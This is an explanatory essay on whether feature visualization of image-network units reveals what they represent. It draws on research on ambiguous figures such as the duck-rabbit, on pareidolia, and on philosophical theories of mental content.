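# Does feature visualization show what a network represents, or what it can be pushed to see?

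## How feature visualization works and the two ways to read its pictures

Feature visualization is a method for studying artificial neural networks that process images. A researcher picks one part of a trained network, and a computer constructs an image that makes that part respond as strongly as possible. These images tend to look like odd textures or heaps of eyes, wheels and fur. Researchers use them to work out what the chosen part does, but disagree about how much the images can reveal.

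### Networks, units and activations

An image network takes in a picture as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each color, and passes them through layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by a set of weights and adds up the products. In most image networks, it then outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. This output is the neuron's activation for the picture. In the last layer of a classifier, each neuron corresponds to a label such as "banana".

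Engineers train the network by running it on a large collection of labeled photographs. An algorithm gradually adjusts the weights until the network labels most of the photographs correctly. Nobody chooses what the neurons in the middle layers will respond to, so people have to find out after training.

Much of this research concerns one network, InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. It won the classification task in the 2014 ImageNet challenge, a contest in sorting photographs into categories, according to *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*. Its layers have names such as mixed3b and mixed4a, and mixed3b is nearer the input. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies each small detector at every position in the image. All the copies of one detector make up a channel. A channel therefore produces a grid of activations, which researchers usually average into a single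 number.

A "unit" is the part of a network under study. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) defines it as a smaller part of a network that can have a meaning of its own, and considers only parts that output one number. These include neurons, channels, directions (weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer), and the features of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activity as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero for any given image, and to rebuild the original activity from that list. Each entry in the list is a feature, and researchers hope each feature will correspond to one recognizable thing even where single neurons do not. The choice of unit matters because, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out, each kind comes with different assumptions about what makes a unit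 interpretable.

### How the picture comes about

Feature visualization works by activation maximization, which starts with an image of random noise. The computer runs the image through the network and records the activation of the chosen unit. It then works backwards through the layers to compute the gradient, which gives the rate at which the activation would rise if each pixel value were slightly brighter. The computer adds a small multiple of the gradient to the image, brightening some pixels and darkening others, and runs the altered image through the network again. After hundreds or thousands of rounds, the noise has usually turned into a pattern.

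The network's weights stay fixed during feature visualization. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, compare the process to training, which uses the same calculus but changes the weights instead of the images.

In symbols, the procedure aims at

x* = argmax [f(x) − λR(x)]

where x is an image and f(x) is the unit's activation for that image. R(x) is the regularizer, a penalty that grows as the image becomes less like a photograph, for instance because neighboring pixels differ sharply. The number λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. "Argmax" means the image at which the quantity in brackets is largest, and x* is the name of that image. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, write the objective in this form, with a different letter for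 f. Each round of the procedure then takes the current image x and replaces it with

x + η[∇f(x) − λ∇R(x)]

where ∇ stands for the gradient and η is the size of the step. The penalty has a practical purpose: without it the image usually fills with fine-grained noise that drives the unit hard and resembles nothing.

For a neuron in the first layer, the image that maximizes its activation can be worked out by hand. Before the cut-off at zero, the activation is w·x + b, where x is the image, w is the neuron's weights and b is a constant. The gradient is w for every image, so each step adds more of the same pattern. Among images of a fixed overall size ρ, the one that maximizes the activation is ρw/‖w‖, which is the weights displayed as a picture. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) makes this observation. It explains some of the method's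 appeal, since here the picture shows nearly everything the neuron computes. In deeper layers, the gradient changes as the image changes. The activation can have many separate peaks, and the procedure is only guaranteed to climb one of them.

### From digits to DeepDream

The idea came from neuroscience. In the 1950s Hubel and Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from cells in its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for a bar of light at a particular orientation. Neuroscientists call such an image the cell's preferred stimulus. Erhan and colleagues looked for preferred stimuli in artificial networks and named the method activation maximization.

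Their networks were small, some trained on handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and others on 12 by 12 patches of natural images. They ran the procedure from nine random starting images per unit and were surprised to find that most runs arrived at roughly the same pattern. They suggested that such a pattern could be "a good first-order representation of what a unit is doing". But they found that the runs no longer converged on one pattern with patches of 20 by 20 pixels, and doubted that units in networks trained on much larger images would have a simple representation at all.

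Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) still produced larger images in *Inceptionism*, a post on Google's research blog. They turned noise into images of bananas by maximizing a classifier's response to that label, with a constraint that kept the image's statistics close to those of photographs. They recommended the technique as a check on what a network had learned. Their pictures for "dumbbell" all included a muscular arm, and they guessed that the training photographs might never have shown a dumbbell without someone lifting it. They also tried starting from an ordinary photograph and amplifying whatever a whole layer responded to in it, so that a cloud that looked faintly like a bird became a detailed bird. Two weeks later they released the code in a second post, *DeepDream* (2015), and people came to use that name for the hallucinatory images they made with it.

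Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) brought the method back to single units in *Feature Visualization*, an article in the online journal Distill. Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) describes this as the shift from what is "interesting to the network" to what individual neurons do. Olah and colleagues optimized each image for 2,560 steps, and shifted, rotated and rescaled it slightly at random before every step, so that only patterns that survived these changes could build up. Most of their pictures are of channels. The article's online appendix covers the channels of GoogLeNet from layer 3a to layer 5b. The pictures of early channels look like wallpaper, because each neuron in a channel responds to a small region and the picture tiles those regions side by side.

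Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, count this work and the 2020 studies of connected units that followed it among the foundations of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a network does by its internal workings. The field has since moved largely to language models and sparse autoencoders, but it still uses the older method. *SALVE* (2025), for example, applies activation maximization to the features of a sparse autoencoder.

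### Why not just look at photographs?

An easier way to find out what a unit responds to is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and look at the ones that activate the unit most. Researchers call these dataset examples. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert argue for optimization despite the extra work because it is supposed to separate the causes of a response from things that merely accompany those causes.

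In a photograph, whatever activates a unit usually appears alongside other things. Nguyen and colleagues note that if a unit responds to a picture of a bird on a branch, one cannot tell whether the bird or the branch is responsible. In the 2017 article, one unit in layer mixed4a responds to photographs of baseballs, but its optimized image suggests stripes. Another responds to animal faces, but its optimized image suggests snouts. Because the optimizer starts from noise, it can produce stripes without a baseball if stripes are what raises the activation. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) make the stronger claim that the picture establishes a causal link, because the optimizer added everything in it to make the neuron fire more.

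That argument supports only the causal claim that the finished pattern is enough to produce a strong response. But the photographs that activate the unit may do so through a different pattern. The regularizer also affects the picture, so some of what appears there may not have raised the activation.

The worry about photographs still applies. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) studied features in a network that mixes information from across the whole image. They found that the patch where a feature is most active often only co-occurs with whatever makes the feature fire. One feature seemed to respond to open mouths, but it depended on eyes and a nose appearing together with the mouth, as in a roaring face. They found this by tracing activations in real images back to the patches responsible, then checked the result by inserting patches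 and measuring the response. Researchers can therefore look for causes without synthesizing an image, so the weakness of dataset examples is not enough on its own to justify optimization.

### The dog and the spoon

Ordinary optimization gives a single picture for unit 143 of layer mixed4a. The picture shows a pair of eyes and edges that all curve downward. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert remark that someone who saw only this picture might conclude that the unit responds to the tops of dogs' heads.

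They then optimized several images at once, adding a reward for differences between them. For each image, they computed a table of how strongly every pair of channels in a layer responds at the same positions, which summarizes the image's textures regardless of where they lie. The reward increases as these tables become less alike. (In symbols, the extra term is −Σ cos(G_a, G_b), where G_a and G_b are the tables for two different images, cos measures their similarity, and the sum runs over all pairs.) Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upward, but all of them had fur. They revised their guess to fur texture and checked it against the dataset examples, which broadly supported it. One of the photographs that activated the unit showed a spoon with a color and texture close to those of a dog's coat.

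The first picture did activate the unit, but it would have led a viewer to make wrong predictions. Someone who read it as "tops of dogs' heads" would expect the unit to respond little to a furry texture with no head in sight, and not at all to cutlery. Correcting that reading took more generated pictures, and then photographs. The paper also reports that the extra reward for making the images differ can itself introduce unrelated objects, including eyes.

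### Two claims about one picture

People who present a feature visualization may mean either that the image strongly activates the unit or that the unit represents what the image seems to show.

Anyone with access to the network can check whether an image strongly drives a detector by running the image through the network and comparing the activation with those for photographs. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) optimized images for a model that predicts brain activity. For the fusiform face area, a region known for its response to faces, their images produced about four times as much predicted activity as a photograph of a face. They call these images super-stimuli, artificial inputs that drive a detector harder than the things it normally detects, and contrast them with typical examples. They did not conclude that the images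 show what a face looks like to that region.

The stronger claim is common and often made in passing. Mordvintsev and colleagues wrote of visualizing "the network's representation of a fork". *SALVE* says the optimized image reveals the visual pattern that a feature has learned to detect. *Visualizing Weights* compares the pictures to automatic variable names for neurons, and such a name is hard to disregard once every diagram uses it for the unit. Some researchers use the pictures more cautiously. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues gave seven arguments that certain units in InceptionV1 detect curves, and feature visualization was one of them. Others relied on drawings of curves, rotated photographs and an attempt to rebuild the detectors by setting the weights by hand.

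Getting from the weaker claim to the stronger takes three steps. Feature visualization produces a picture for the unit, a viewer describes the picture, and the description is taken to state the unit's content, meaning whatever the unit's activity is about. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) describes a system that automates all three. The system optimizes an image for the neurons that contribute to a prediction, treats the image as representing the features those neurons encode, and translates it into words.

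The picture shows an input that pushes a unit's activation to the extreme end of its range, and it depends on the optimizer's settings as well as on the network. For this reason, *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026), a study of networks that classify tissue samples, warns against taking such images as faithful reconstructions of how a network decides. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier warning by Leavitt and Morcos that the pictures encourage people to assume, without checking, that they are representative of a neuron's behavior.

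Cammarata and colleagues, in *Curve Detectors* (2020), did check whether the picture of one curve unit matched what the unit responds to. The unit is active in only 11 percent of cases across the dataset, and usually weakly, so a picture of its maximum could have missed most of what it does. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and unrelated images. The strongest activations went with clear curves, as the picture suggested, and weaker ones with curves that were too flat or slightly turned. Curves and imperfect curves made up 55 percent of the total when each level of activation was weighted by its contribution to the unit's average output. This is decent support for the picture, but the remainder is large. Cammarata and colleagues attribute it to labeling errors and to noisy images that activated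 the unit.

The viewer has to describe the picture. Cammarata and colleagues call reading these images "a bit of a skill", and the dog's head is an inexperienced reading, or at least a hasty one. But the viewer can test a description by using it to predict which new images will activate the unit.

Even a description that passes every such test doesn't settle what a unit represents. Suppose "fur texture" predicts the responses of unit 143 very well, including its response to the spoon. That response is a mistake if the unit represents dog fur, but correct if it represents a texture that dog fur happens to share with some spoons. The activation and the picture are the same in both cases.

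## Ambiguous figures and seeing-as

Someone has to see a dog's head in a unit's feature visualization before concluding that the unit represents dogs' heads. Philosophers and psychologists have studied this kind of seeing with ambiguous figures, drawings that a person can see in either of two incompatible ways.

### The duck-rabbit

The best-known ambiguous figure is a drawing of an animal's head with two long prongs on one side. It can be seen as a duck, with the prongs as its bill, or as a rabbit facing the other way, with the prongs as its ears. A small dent at the back of the duck's head becomes the rabbit's mouth. The German humor magazine *Fliegende Blätter* printed the earliest known version on October 23, 1892, with the question "Which animals are most like each other?" *Harper's Weekly* ran a version four weeks later, and the psychologist Joseph Jastrow based his 1899 version on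 that one, according to MathWorld's *Rabbit-Duck Illusion*.

Ludwig Wittgenstein discussed the drawing in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Part II, section xi. He started with the more ordinary experience of looking at a face and suddenly noticing its likeness to another. The face has not changed, "and yet I see it differently" (quoted in Active Archives' *The 'dawning' of an aspect*). Wittgenstein called this noticing an aspect, and he distinguished the moment when an aspect dawns on someone from the continuous seeing of it. A person who has only ever seen the rabbit will say "It's a rabbit", and would find it odd to say "I'm seeing it as a rabbit". The second sentence makes sense only to someone who knows the drawing can be seen another way.

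When a viewer stops seeing the duck-rabbit figure as a duck and starts seeing it as a rabbit, the lines stay the same, and copying them before and after the switch would produce the same drawing twice. Wittgenstein also rejected the idea that the viewer has a private inner picture which has changed. He wrote of a "difference of category between the two 'objects' of sight" (quoted in Artefacts of Writing's *Wittgenstein's duck-rabbit*, 2021). A person asked what they see can copy the lines or name a likeness, and the likeness is not an additional mark on the page.

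Wittgenstein wrote that the dawning of an aspect seems half visual experience and half thought. He did not think the viewer has simply drawn a new conclusion, because to interpret something is to form a hypothesis, which may turn out to be false, and "now it's a rabbit" is not a hypothesis about the drawing. But noticing an aspect also differs from seeing a color, since one can try to see the duck on request and cannot try to see a green leaf as red.

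This makes it hard to say what a mistake would be. Dinishak, a philosopher who has written on these remarks, asks whether accuracy is the main standard for judging such experiences and treats them as an in-between case. If one person sees a duck and another sees a rabbit, they don't disagree, but someone who insisted that the drawing could only be a duck would be wrong. McGinn, in *Understanding the Duck-Rabbit*, objects even to calling the drawing ambiguous. A word such as "bank" is ambiguous because a speaker can mean either of two things by it, and staring at the word does not make its meaning flip.

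### Theory, intention and attention

Norwood Russell Hanson applied Wittgenstein's remarks to the philosophy of science. In *Patterns of Discovery* (1958), he imagined the astronomers Tycho Brahe and Johannes Kepler watching the dawn together. The same light reaches their eyes, but Tycho, who believes that the sun circles the earth, sees the sun rise, while Kepler sees the horizon turn away from a stationary sun. Hanson denied that they first see the same thing and then interpret it differently. In another example, a physicist looking at a piece of laboratory glassware sees an X-ray tube, but a child does not. People who learn to read feature visualizations presumably acquire this kind of skill.

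Knowing the facts about a figure does not always change how it looks, however. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Macpherson (2006), in *Ambiguous Figures and the Content of Experience*, points out that the lines still look unequal to a person who has measured them.

In an essay added to the second edition of *Art and Its Objects* (1980), the philosopher of art Richard Wollheim argued that seeing-as was the wrong model for pictures, and that people instead see things *in* them. Someone who sees a woman in a painting is aware of the paint at the same time, whereas nobody can see the duck-rabbit as a duck and as a rabbit at once. People also see things in clouds and damp-stained walls, where no reading is correct, but the painter's intention makes one reading of a painting correct. A person who has watched too many old films might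 be able to see only the actor Charles Laughton in Holbein's portrait of Henry VIII, and would still be wrong. For a photograph, Wollheim thought the standard depends partly on how the picture came about, so it is correct to see whoever stood in front of the camera.

Bence Nanay gives attention a larger role. In *Attention and Perceptual Content* (2010), he argues that people perceive a thing's properties more specifically when they attend to it, so a shift of attention can change what someone perceives in an unchanging scene. If this is right, a person who sees the duck in the duck-rabbit may perceive the dent only vaguely, and much more definitely once they attend to it as a mouth. Some experimental evidence supports a role of this kind. Peterson and Hochberg (1983), cited in Brandimonte and Gerbino's *Mental image reversal and verbal recoding* (1993), found that local details and the viewer's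 intentions both affect how long each way of seeing a figure lasts.

### Does the experience change, or only the judgment?

When someone looking at the duck-rabbit drawing switches from seeing a duck to seeing a rabbit, the drawing may look different to them, or it may look the same and they have only classified it differently. Which of these happens matters to anyone whose job is interpreting pictures, because a person can withdraw a judgment on reflection but may not be able to stop a drawing from looking like a duck.

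Macpherson argues that a viewer's experience changes when an ambiguous figure switches. A viewer can judge a letter A to be tilted, then judge it to be upright, without seeing a switch, so a change of judgment is not enough to produce one. Switches also happen against the viewer's will. The Necker cube, a line drawing of a transparent box, seems to swap its front and back faces even while people try to hold it steady. In a field of equilateral triangles, all seem to point the same way, and if a viewer manages to make one point elsewhere, its neighbors appear to turn with it.

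The argument from the letter A is the weaker of the two. It shows that some judgments occur without a switch, but a switch might still be a special, involuntary kind of judgment. Macpherson's evidence also relies partly on people's reports of their own experience.

In *Seeing-As in the Light of Vision Science*, Block proposes adaptation as a test that relies less on introspection. After someone stares at a waterfall, the rocks beside it seem to drift upward, because the visual system has become less sensitive to downward motion. Block argues that perception adapts in this way but thought does not. No one has reported, for instance, that a morally ambiguous situation flips between two interpretations every few seconds.

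Schwiedrzik and Melloni ran an experiment that separates the effect of an image from the effect of how the viewer judged it. People looked for four seconds at a grid that leaned toward one diagonal or the other and reported which way it leaned. They then judged a second grid that was balanced between the two diagonals. People tended to give the same answer twice. But the more the first grid leaned one way, the more often they saw the second leaning the other way. The size of this second effect, a form of adaptation, did not depend on what they had reported about the first grid. The adaptation therefore followed the grid and not the viewer's judgment of it. Brain scans showed this adaptation only in early visual areas.

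This is good evidence that one simple kind of adaptation is perceptual. It extends to ducks and rabbits only if adaptation also causes ambiguous figures to switch. Block thinks it does, but Horlitz and O'Leary explain some of the evidence differently. They argue that looking at an unambiguous version of a figure for a long time gives the viewer time to find the alternative, rather than tiring the visual system. *Seeing fast and thinking slow*, a review of Block's 2023 book on the subject, lists whether cognition ever adapts as an open question.

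Philosophers also disagree about whether a switch requires concepts. Macpherson discusses a thought experiment in which a child has no concept of a duck or a rabbit, but fears ducks and is curious about rabbits. If the child sometimes reacted to the drawing with fear and sometimes with curiosity, it would apparently be switching without the concepts. *Three Kinds of Nonconceptual Seeing-as* suggests that seeing the drawing as a duck could mean placing it nearer to ducks than to rabbits in a mental space that orders things by how similar they look, which takes no concept of a duck. *Children's understanding of ambiguous figures* reports, however, that real children tried to reverse a figure only once they understood that one figure can have two interpretations. So a viewer may need to know that there is a second reading to look for, even if seeing it takes no concept of a rabbit.

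### Faces, letters and squares

Block also raises a problem that applies directly to units. People can recognize unfamiliar pictures shown at six per second, which leaves little time for knowledge or context to help, so they must be relying on combinations of shape, color and texture. Some combination of simple features must therefore be present whenever people recognize a face. The problem is how to find out whether the visual system represents faces or only that combination.

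Susilo, McKone and Edwards (2010) tested whether vision handles faces purely as shapes. After staring at a tall shape, people see other shapes as shorter than they are, even shapes of a different kind. The experimenters varied the height of the eyes in a face, which changes its proportions much as moving the crossbar changes a letter T. Participants stared at a face or a T for four seconds and then judged the proportions of another face or T. If vision handles faces purely as shapes, staring at a T should affect faces as much as staring at a face does. This was nearly true of upside-down faces, where only 8 percent of the effect was specific to faces, but with upright faces the figure was 55 percent. Block grants that no single result can exclude every explanation in terms of simple features, since upright and inverted faces differ in those too.

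Some pairs of descriptions cannot be separated this way. Macpherson's main example is a square standing on one corner, which people can see as a diamond or as a tilted square. Every square is also a regular diamond, so any object that could cause one experience is also suited to cause the other. Macpherson concludes that a theory on which experiences represent whatever causes them under good conditions cannot explain the difference. Orlandi, in *Ambiguous figures and representationalism*, defends the theory against this objection and argues that people can switch between ways of seeing a figure without sophisticated concepts. Whoever is right, looking at more squares would not settle whether someone was seeing a diamond or a tilted square.

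### What makes people see one thing and not the other

Peter and Susanne Brugger showed the duck-rabbit to 265 people at Easter and 276 people in October. They questioned visitors entering Zurich Zoo, before they had seen the animals, and chose cloudless days so that nobody had been looking at animal-shaped clouds. The most common answer at Easter was a bunny, while in October most people named a bird. Felton (2022), in *The Time Of Year Affects How You See This Optical Illusion*, reports that the pattern held for children aged 2 to 10 and for visitors aged 11 to 93. The Bruggers attributed the difference to expectation, which is plausible, but they compared different people on two days, and the Easter crowd may have differed in other ways.

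In a larger study, *Orientation and Experience in the Perception of Form*, Kihlstrom, Peterson and colleagues (2018) showed 2,043 students in the United States and Australia a silhouette that looks like a whale or a kangaroo. Each student saw it in just one of 12 orientations, spaced 30 degrees apart. The researchers told the students that the figure was ambiguous and asked them to list everything it looked like.

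All but four students saw the whale or a similar sea animal. Only 44 percent saw the kangaroo or a similar land animal, though the proportion rose to 73 and 74 percent at the two best angles, where the kangaroo stands roughly upright. Of the students living in Australia, 54 percent saw the kangaroo, compared with 31 percent of those living in the United States. Students saw the whale at every angle, presumably because people are used to seeing whales dive and leap.

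The whale-kangaroo began as a humpback in a mobile of whales bought at an aquarium. A member of the researchers' group noticed that its silhouette also looked like a kangaroo. The researchers then smoothed the whale's hump and flipper and lengthened its snout to make a better kangaroo tail, so the resemblance in the experiment was partly deliberate. But the kangaroo was visible before these changes, and nobody had designed it. Students who saw both animals rated how clearly the figure resembled each one, giving the kangaroo an average of 3.24 out of 5 and the whale 3.95.

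Words alone can change how people see an ambiguous figure. In a study by the psychologist Kyle Mathewson, people looked at two identical duck-rabbits side by side, which most viewers see as two ducks or two rabbits. Telling them to imagine a duck about to eat a rabbit helped them see one of each. Telling them to imagine a duck beside a rabbit did not have the same effect. Mathewson explains in Live Science's *What This Optical Illusion Reveals About the Human Brain* that this is because the second phrase does not specify which figure is which. A caption can therefore assign a reading to each part of a picture, as well as encourage people to look for ducks and rabbits in general.

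In *Do ambiguous images provide psychological insights*, Wiseman and Watt (2025) used four figures to test claims, made in many social media posts, that what people see first is a clue to their character. They found no support for many of these claims, although what people saw first in the duck-rabbit was associated with some measures of personality and optimism.

### Remembering a picture under a name

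People often rely on their memory of a picture, or on the name they gave it. In 1985 Chambers and Reisberg tested whether people who remember the duck-rabbit as one animal can find the other in their mental image. They taught participants about reversible figures using other examples, then showed them the duck-rabbit for five seconds, so that they would see only one animal. Nobody could find the second animal in their mental image, even when told that there was one. When the participants drew the figure from memory, all of them found the second animal in their drawings. They had remembered the shape well enough, but could not reinterpret it without seeing it again.

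Later experiments showed that people can sometimes reinterpret a mental image, so Chambers and Reisberg's conclusion that an image comes with its interpretation already attached was too strong. In 1989 Finke, Pinker and Farah asked people to imagine a letter D on its side on top of a letter J, and many reported an umbrella. Hyman and Neisser asked participants to reverse a remembered duck-rabbit, and 11 of 20 did so when told to treat the back of the animal's head as the front of another animal's. In *Mental images can be ambiguous*, Peterson, Kihlstrom and colleagues distinguished switches that only give the parts a new meaning from switches that also exchange front and back or top and bottom. The duck-rabbit requires both changes, and exchanging front and back is harder to do in the mind than giving the parts a new meaning.

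All of these studies showed people an example of a reversible figure beforehand, which may have prompted some of them to notice the second reading while still looking at the test figure. Kamermans, Pouw and colleagues (2017), in *Reinterpretation in visual imagery is possible without visual cues*, therefore had people memorize figures that look like something else when turned upside down, and explained reversible figures only afterward. Of the 36 participants who had not noticed a second reading while memorizing, 11 found one by rotating the figure in their minds. So some people can reinterpret a picture from memory, but most of these participants failed to.

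Brandimonte and Gerbino traced part of the difficulty to naming. They asked some participants to repeat "la-la" while looking at the duck-rabbit, which makes it hard to silently name the picture, and these participants were better at reversing it from memory. In related experiments, pictures that were hard to name became harder to reinterpret once the experimenters labeled them. Someone who has labeled a visualization "dog's head" and now thinks about it from memory is in a similar position, and would benefit from looking at the picture again.

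### Seeing faces in objects

People also see things in patterns that nobody designed to be ambiguous. Pareidolia is the tendency to see a meaningful thing, usually a face, where there is none. Wardle, Taubert and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid and dynamic processing of face pareidolia in the human brain*, paired 32 photographs of objects that seem to have faces with 32 photographs of similar objects that do not, and added 32 human faces. Twenty people rated how easily they could see a face in each picture, from 0 to 10. Human faces averaged 9.96, the objects with illusory faces 6.27 and the matching objects 0.70.

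The researchers then recorded other people's brain activity as they viewed the same pictures, and trained a program to tell from the activity which kind of picture a person was looking at. Of the four brain regions examined, only the two that specialize in faces showed different activity for objects with illusory faces and matching objects without them. The difference between illusory faces and ordinary objects was clearest about 160 milliseconds after the picture appeared, which was also when human faces stood out from objects. Human faces stood out again at about 260 milliseconds, but by then the brain responded to illusory faces much as it did to any other object.

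Wardle and colleagues infer that the brain has a fast face detector tuned to miss few real faces, which results in many false alarms. The early response fits this better than the idea that people slowly reason their way from knobs and holes to eyes and a mouth. A viewer can thus see a face in a bell pepper immediately and vividly while knowing that it is a pepper.

### Calling a visualization a dog's head

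Suppose a viewer looks at the first optimized picture for unit 143 and calls it the top of a dog's head. The marks allow that reading but don't require it, and the viewer's expectations and the neighboring pictures may encourage it without affecting the unit. ImageNet contains more than a hundred breeds of dog, so people who work with networks trained on it expect to find dog detectors. If the neighboring pictures look like dogs, they may influence the viewer in the same way as the ducks that Wittgenstein imagined around a duck-rabbit.

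The viewer may also be quite sure of the dog, and other viewers may agree, even if a dog had no part in producing the picture. At the best angles, three-quarters of the students saw a kangaroo in a figure made from a whale. Using Kihlstrom and colleagues' procedure, a researcher could remove the caption and the neighboring pictures, rotate the image, and ask people who know nothing about the network to list everything they see. This would at least show how much of the description comes from the viewer.

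The comparison with the duck-rabbit fails in several ways. An illustrator drew the duck-rabbit so that people could see two animals, which guarantees that it has both readings. A computer produced the visualization by raising an activation, so it may have one good reading, twenty, or none. The psychologist Irvin Rock distinguished true ambiguous figures from clouds and inkblots, arguing that people who interpret an inkblot differently still perceive the same shape. Many visualizations may be closer to inkblots. The competing descriptions of unit 143 are also compatible, unlike the duck and the rabbit, because a dog's head has fur and a viewer can see both at once.

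Wollheim's standards of correctness do not help much either. The picture has no painter whose intention could settle what it shows, and it is not a photograph of a dog. Its causal history supports only the claim that the pattern strongly activates the unit.

The visualization is easier to study in one respect. A researcher with access to the network can vary the fur and the head separately and measure the activation, whereas Susilo and colleagues had to infer what human vision was responding to from how faces and letters affected one another.

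## What it takes for a unit to represent something

Testing unit 143 separately on fur and on dogs' heads shows what makes it respond, but not whether its response to the spoon is a mistake, which depends on what the unit represents.

Landau and Keren (2026) point out in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that engineers often use "representation" for any internal encoding of data that a model can work with. In that sense, every working unit helps to represent something. Philosophers usually also require the state to be about something, so that it can be right or wrong. Since the 1970s they have proposed several accounts of what makes a state about something, and researchers have recently begun applying these accounts to neural networks.

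### Why causes are not enough

Smoke means fire because fire causes smoke. Philosophers call this natural meaning, and it cannot be false, because smoke that rises without a fire does not mean fire. But someone can believe that Colleen has measles when she is well, and the belief is still about measles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes attempts to use the causes of a state to explain how it can be about something, and possibly wrong about it.

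These theories arose partly from dissatisfaction with the idea that a mental state represents whatever it resembles. In 1977 Dennis Stampe asked what makes a photograph a picture of Judy when it looks just as much like her identical twin, Trudy. The answer seems to be that Judy stood in front of the camera. By the same reasoning, a feature visualization's resemblance to a dog's head is not enough to show that the unit represents dogs' heads.

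The frog is the standard example of the trouble with causes. When something small and dark moves across a frog's field of view, certain cells fire and the frog shoots out its tongue. Usually it catches a fly, but a small dark pellet can set off the same cells. The example goes back to a 1959 paper by Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues, "What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain". *Use and usability* (2026), a survey of how several disciplines understand representation, cites that paper alongside a 2024 paper on frogs by the philosopher Ruth Millikan.

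Suppose that a state represents whatever causes it. Flies cause the frog's state, so it represents flies. But pellets cause it too, so it represents flies or pellets, and the frog isn't mistaken when a pellet causes it. The same applies to anything else that sets off the cells, so the frog can never make a mistake. Jerry Fodor made this difficulty famous in 1984 as the disjunction problem (a disjunction is a list of alternatives joined by "or"). On this theory, unit 143 represents everything that activates it, including dogs, furry-looking spoons and its own feature visualization.

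One possible repair is to count only what causes the state under normal conditions, such as good light and a clear view. A dog detector would then not represent foxes merely because people mistake foxes for dogs at dusk. But the light reflected from a dog and the image on the retina also cause the state under normal conditions, and the theory gives no reason to exclude them. The repair also doesn't help with the pellet if pellets look like flies to a frog even in good light. According to the encyclopedia entry, philosophers have not agreed on how to separate the causes that determine content from the rest.

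### The gull chick and the striped rod

People who read a unit's content off its feature visualization take the unit to represent whatever activates it most strongly. This might seem to solve the disjunction problem, because the unit's weaker responses to other things could then count as mistakes.

Gull chicks are a counterexample to the view that a response represents whatever triggers it most strongly. A herring gull has a yellow bill with a red patch, and its chicks peck at the patch to get food. In 1950 Niko Tinbergen and A. C. Perdeck found that chicks pecked more at a long, thin red rod with three white stripes at the end than at a parent's bill. On that view, a chick that pecked at its parent would be mistaking the parent for a striped rod. But pecking at parents gets chicks fed, and no gull has a bill like the rod.

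Researchers later found a problem in Tinbergen's work on these chicks, but it concerned the color of the patch, not the rod. According to a 2009 *Nature* news story by John Whitfield, reposted on the blog *Life in Newburgh on Ythan*, Tinbergen had applied a correction factor to his original data that reduced the chicks' apparent preference for colors other than red. The factor came from a second experiment, in which he presented red and black patches equally and the chicks did prefer red. He was open about the correction at first, but his 1951 and 1953 books presented the adjusted results as if they were the original data. Ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues repeated and extended the color experiments in *Tinbergen revisited* (2009).

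Because of the 1950 result, Hailman included an extremely long, thin bill among the models he showed to another species in *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks*. *Pecking response in Lesser Black-backed Gull chicks Larus fuscus* tested explanations for the rod's effect. The experiments gave little support to Tinbergen and Perdeck's suggestion that the rod matches how the parent's bill looks to a newly hatched chick crouching in the nest. Chicks tended to choose food that shared the rod's redness, thinness or white stripes, so the rod may appeal to an inborn preference for certain foods, though the experiments could not rule out other explanations.

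The rod suggests that redness, thinness and stripes affect the chicks' pecking, but it doesn't show what their detector is for. Similarly, a feature visualization can suggest which features affect a unit without showing what the unit is for.

### Content from function

Fred Dretske, the best-known defender of informational theories of content, began with a strict definition of what it is for one thing to indicate another. A state R indicates a condition C if

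P(C | R) = 1

so that whenever R occurs, C is certain to hold, given suitable background conditions. If only people ring doorbells in some neighborhood, a ringing doorbell there indicates that someone is at the door. If manufacturers started making doorbells out of nuts and squirrels began to ring them, it would no longer do so.

A state can misrepresent the world, but it cannot indicate something that is not the case. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that Dretske therefore could not simply equate representing something with carrying information about it. He proposed that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. Evolution or learning gave the state this function because it indicated a certain condition, and the state can later fail to perform it, just as a heart can fail to pump.

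Dretske saw that a thing's function may be hard to determine. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them toward magnetic north, which takes them down into mud with little oxygen, where they can survive. Someone holding a bar magnet nearby can draw them up into water with enough oxygen to kill them. The magnets then misrepresent the bacteria's surroundings if their function is to indicate low oxygen, but they work perfectly if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Natural selection favored the magnets for both, because the bacteria found the mud by following the field.

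Theories that base content on function are called teleological, and they differ on what the frog's cells represent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* sets out the main versions. Millikan determines what a state represents by looking at what uses it, which she calls its consumer. The frog's prey-catching system uses the firing of the cells to aim the tongue, and this helped frogs survive only when there was food where the tongue landed. She concludes that the firing represents frog food, so it misrepresents the pellet. On her view, the firing need not be reliable, as long as it led to food often enough.

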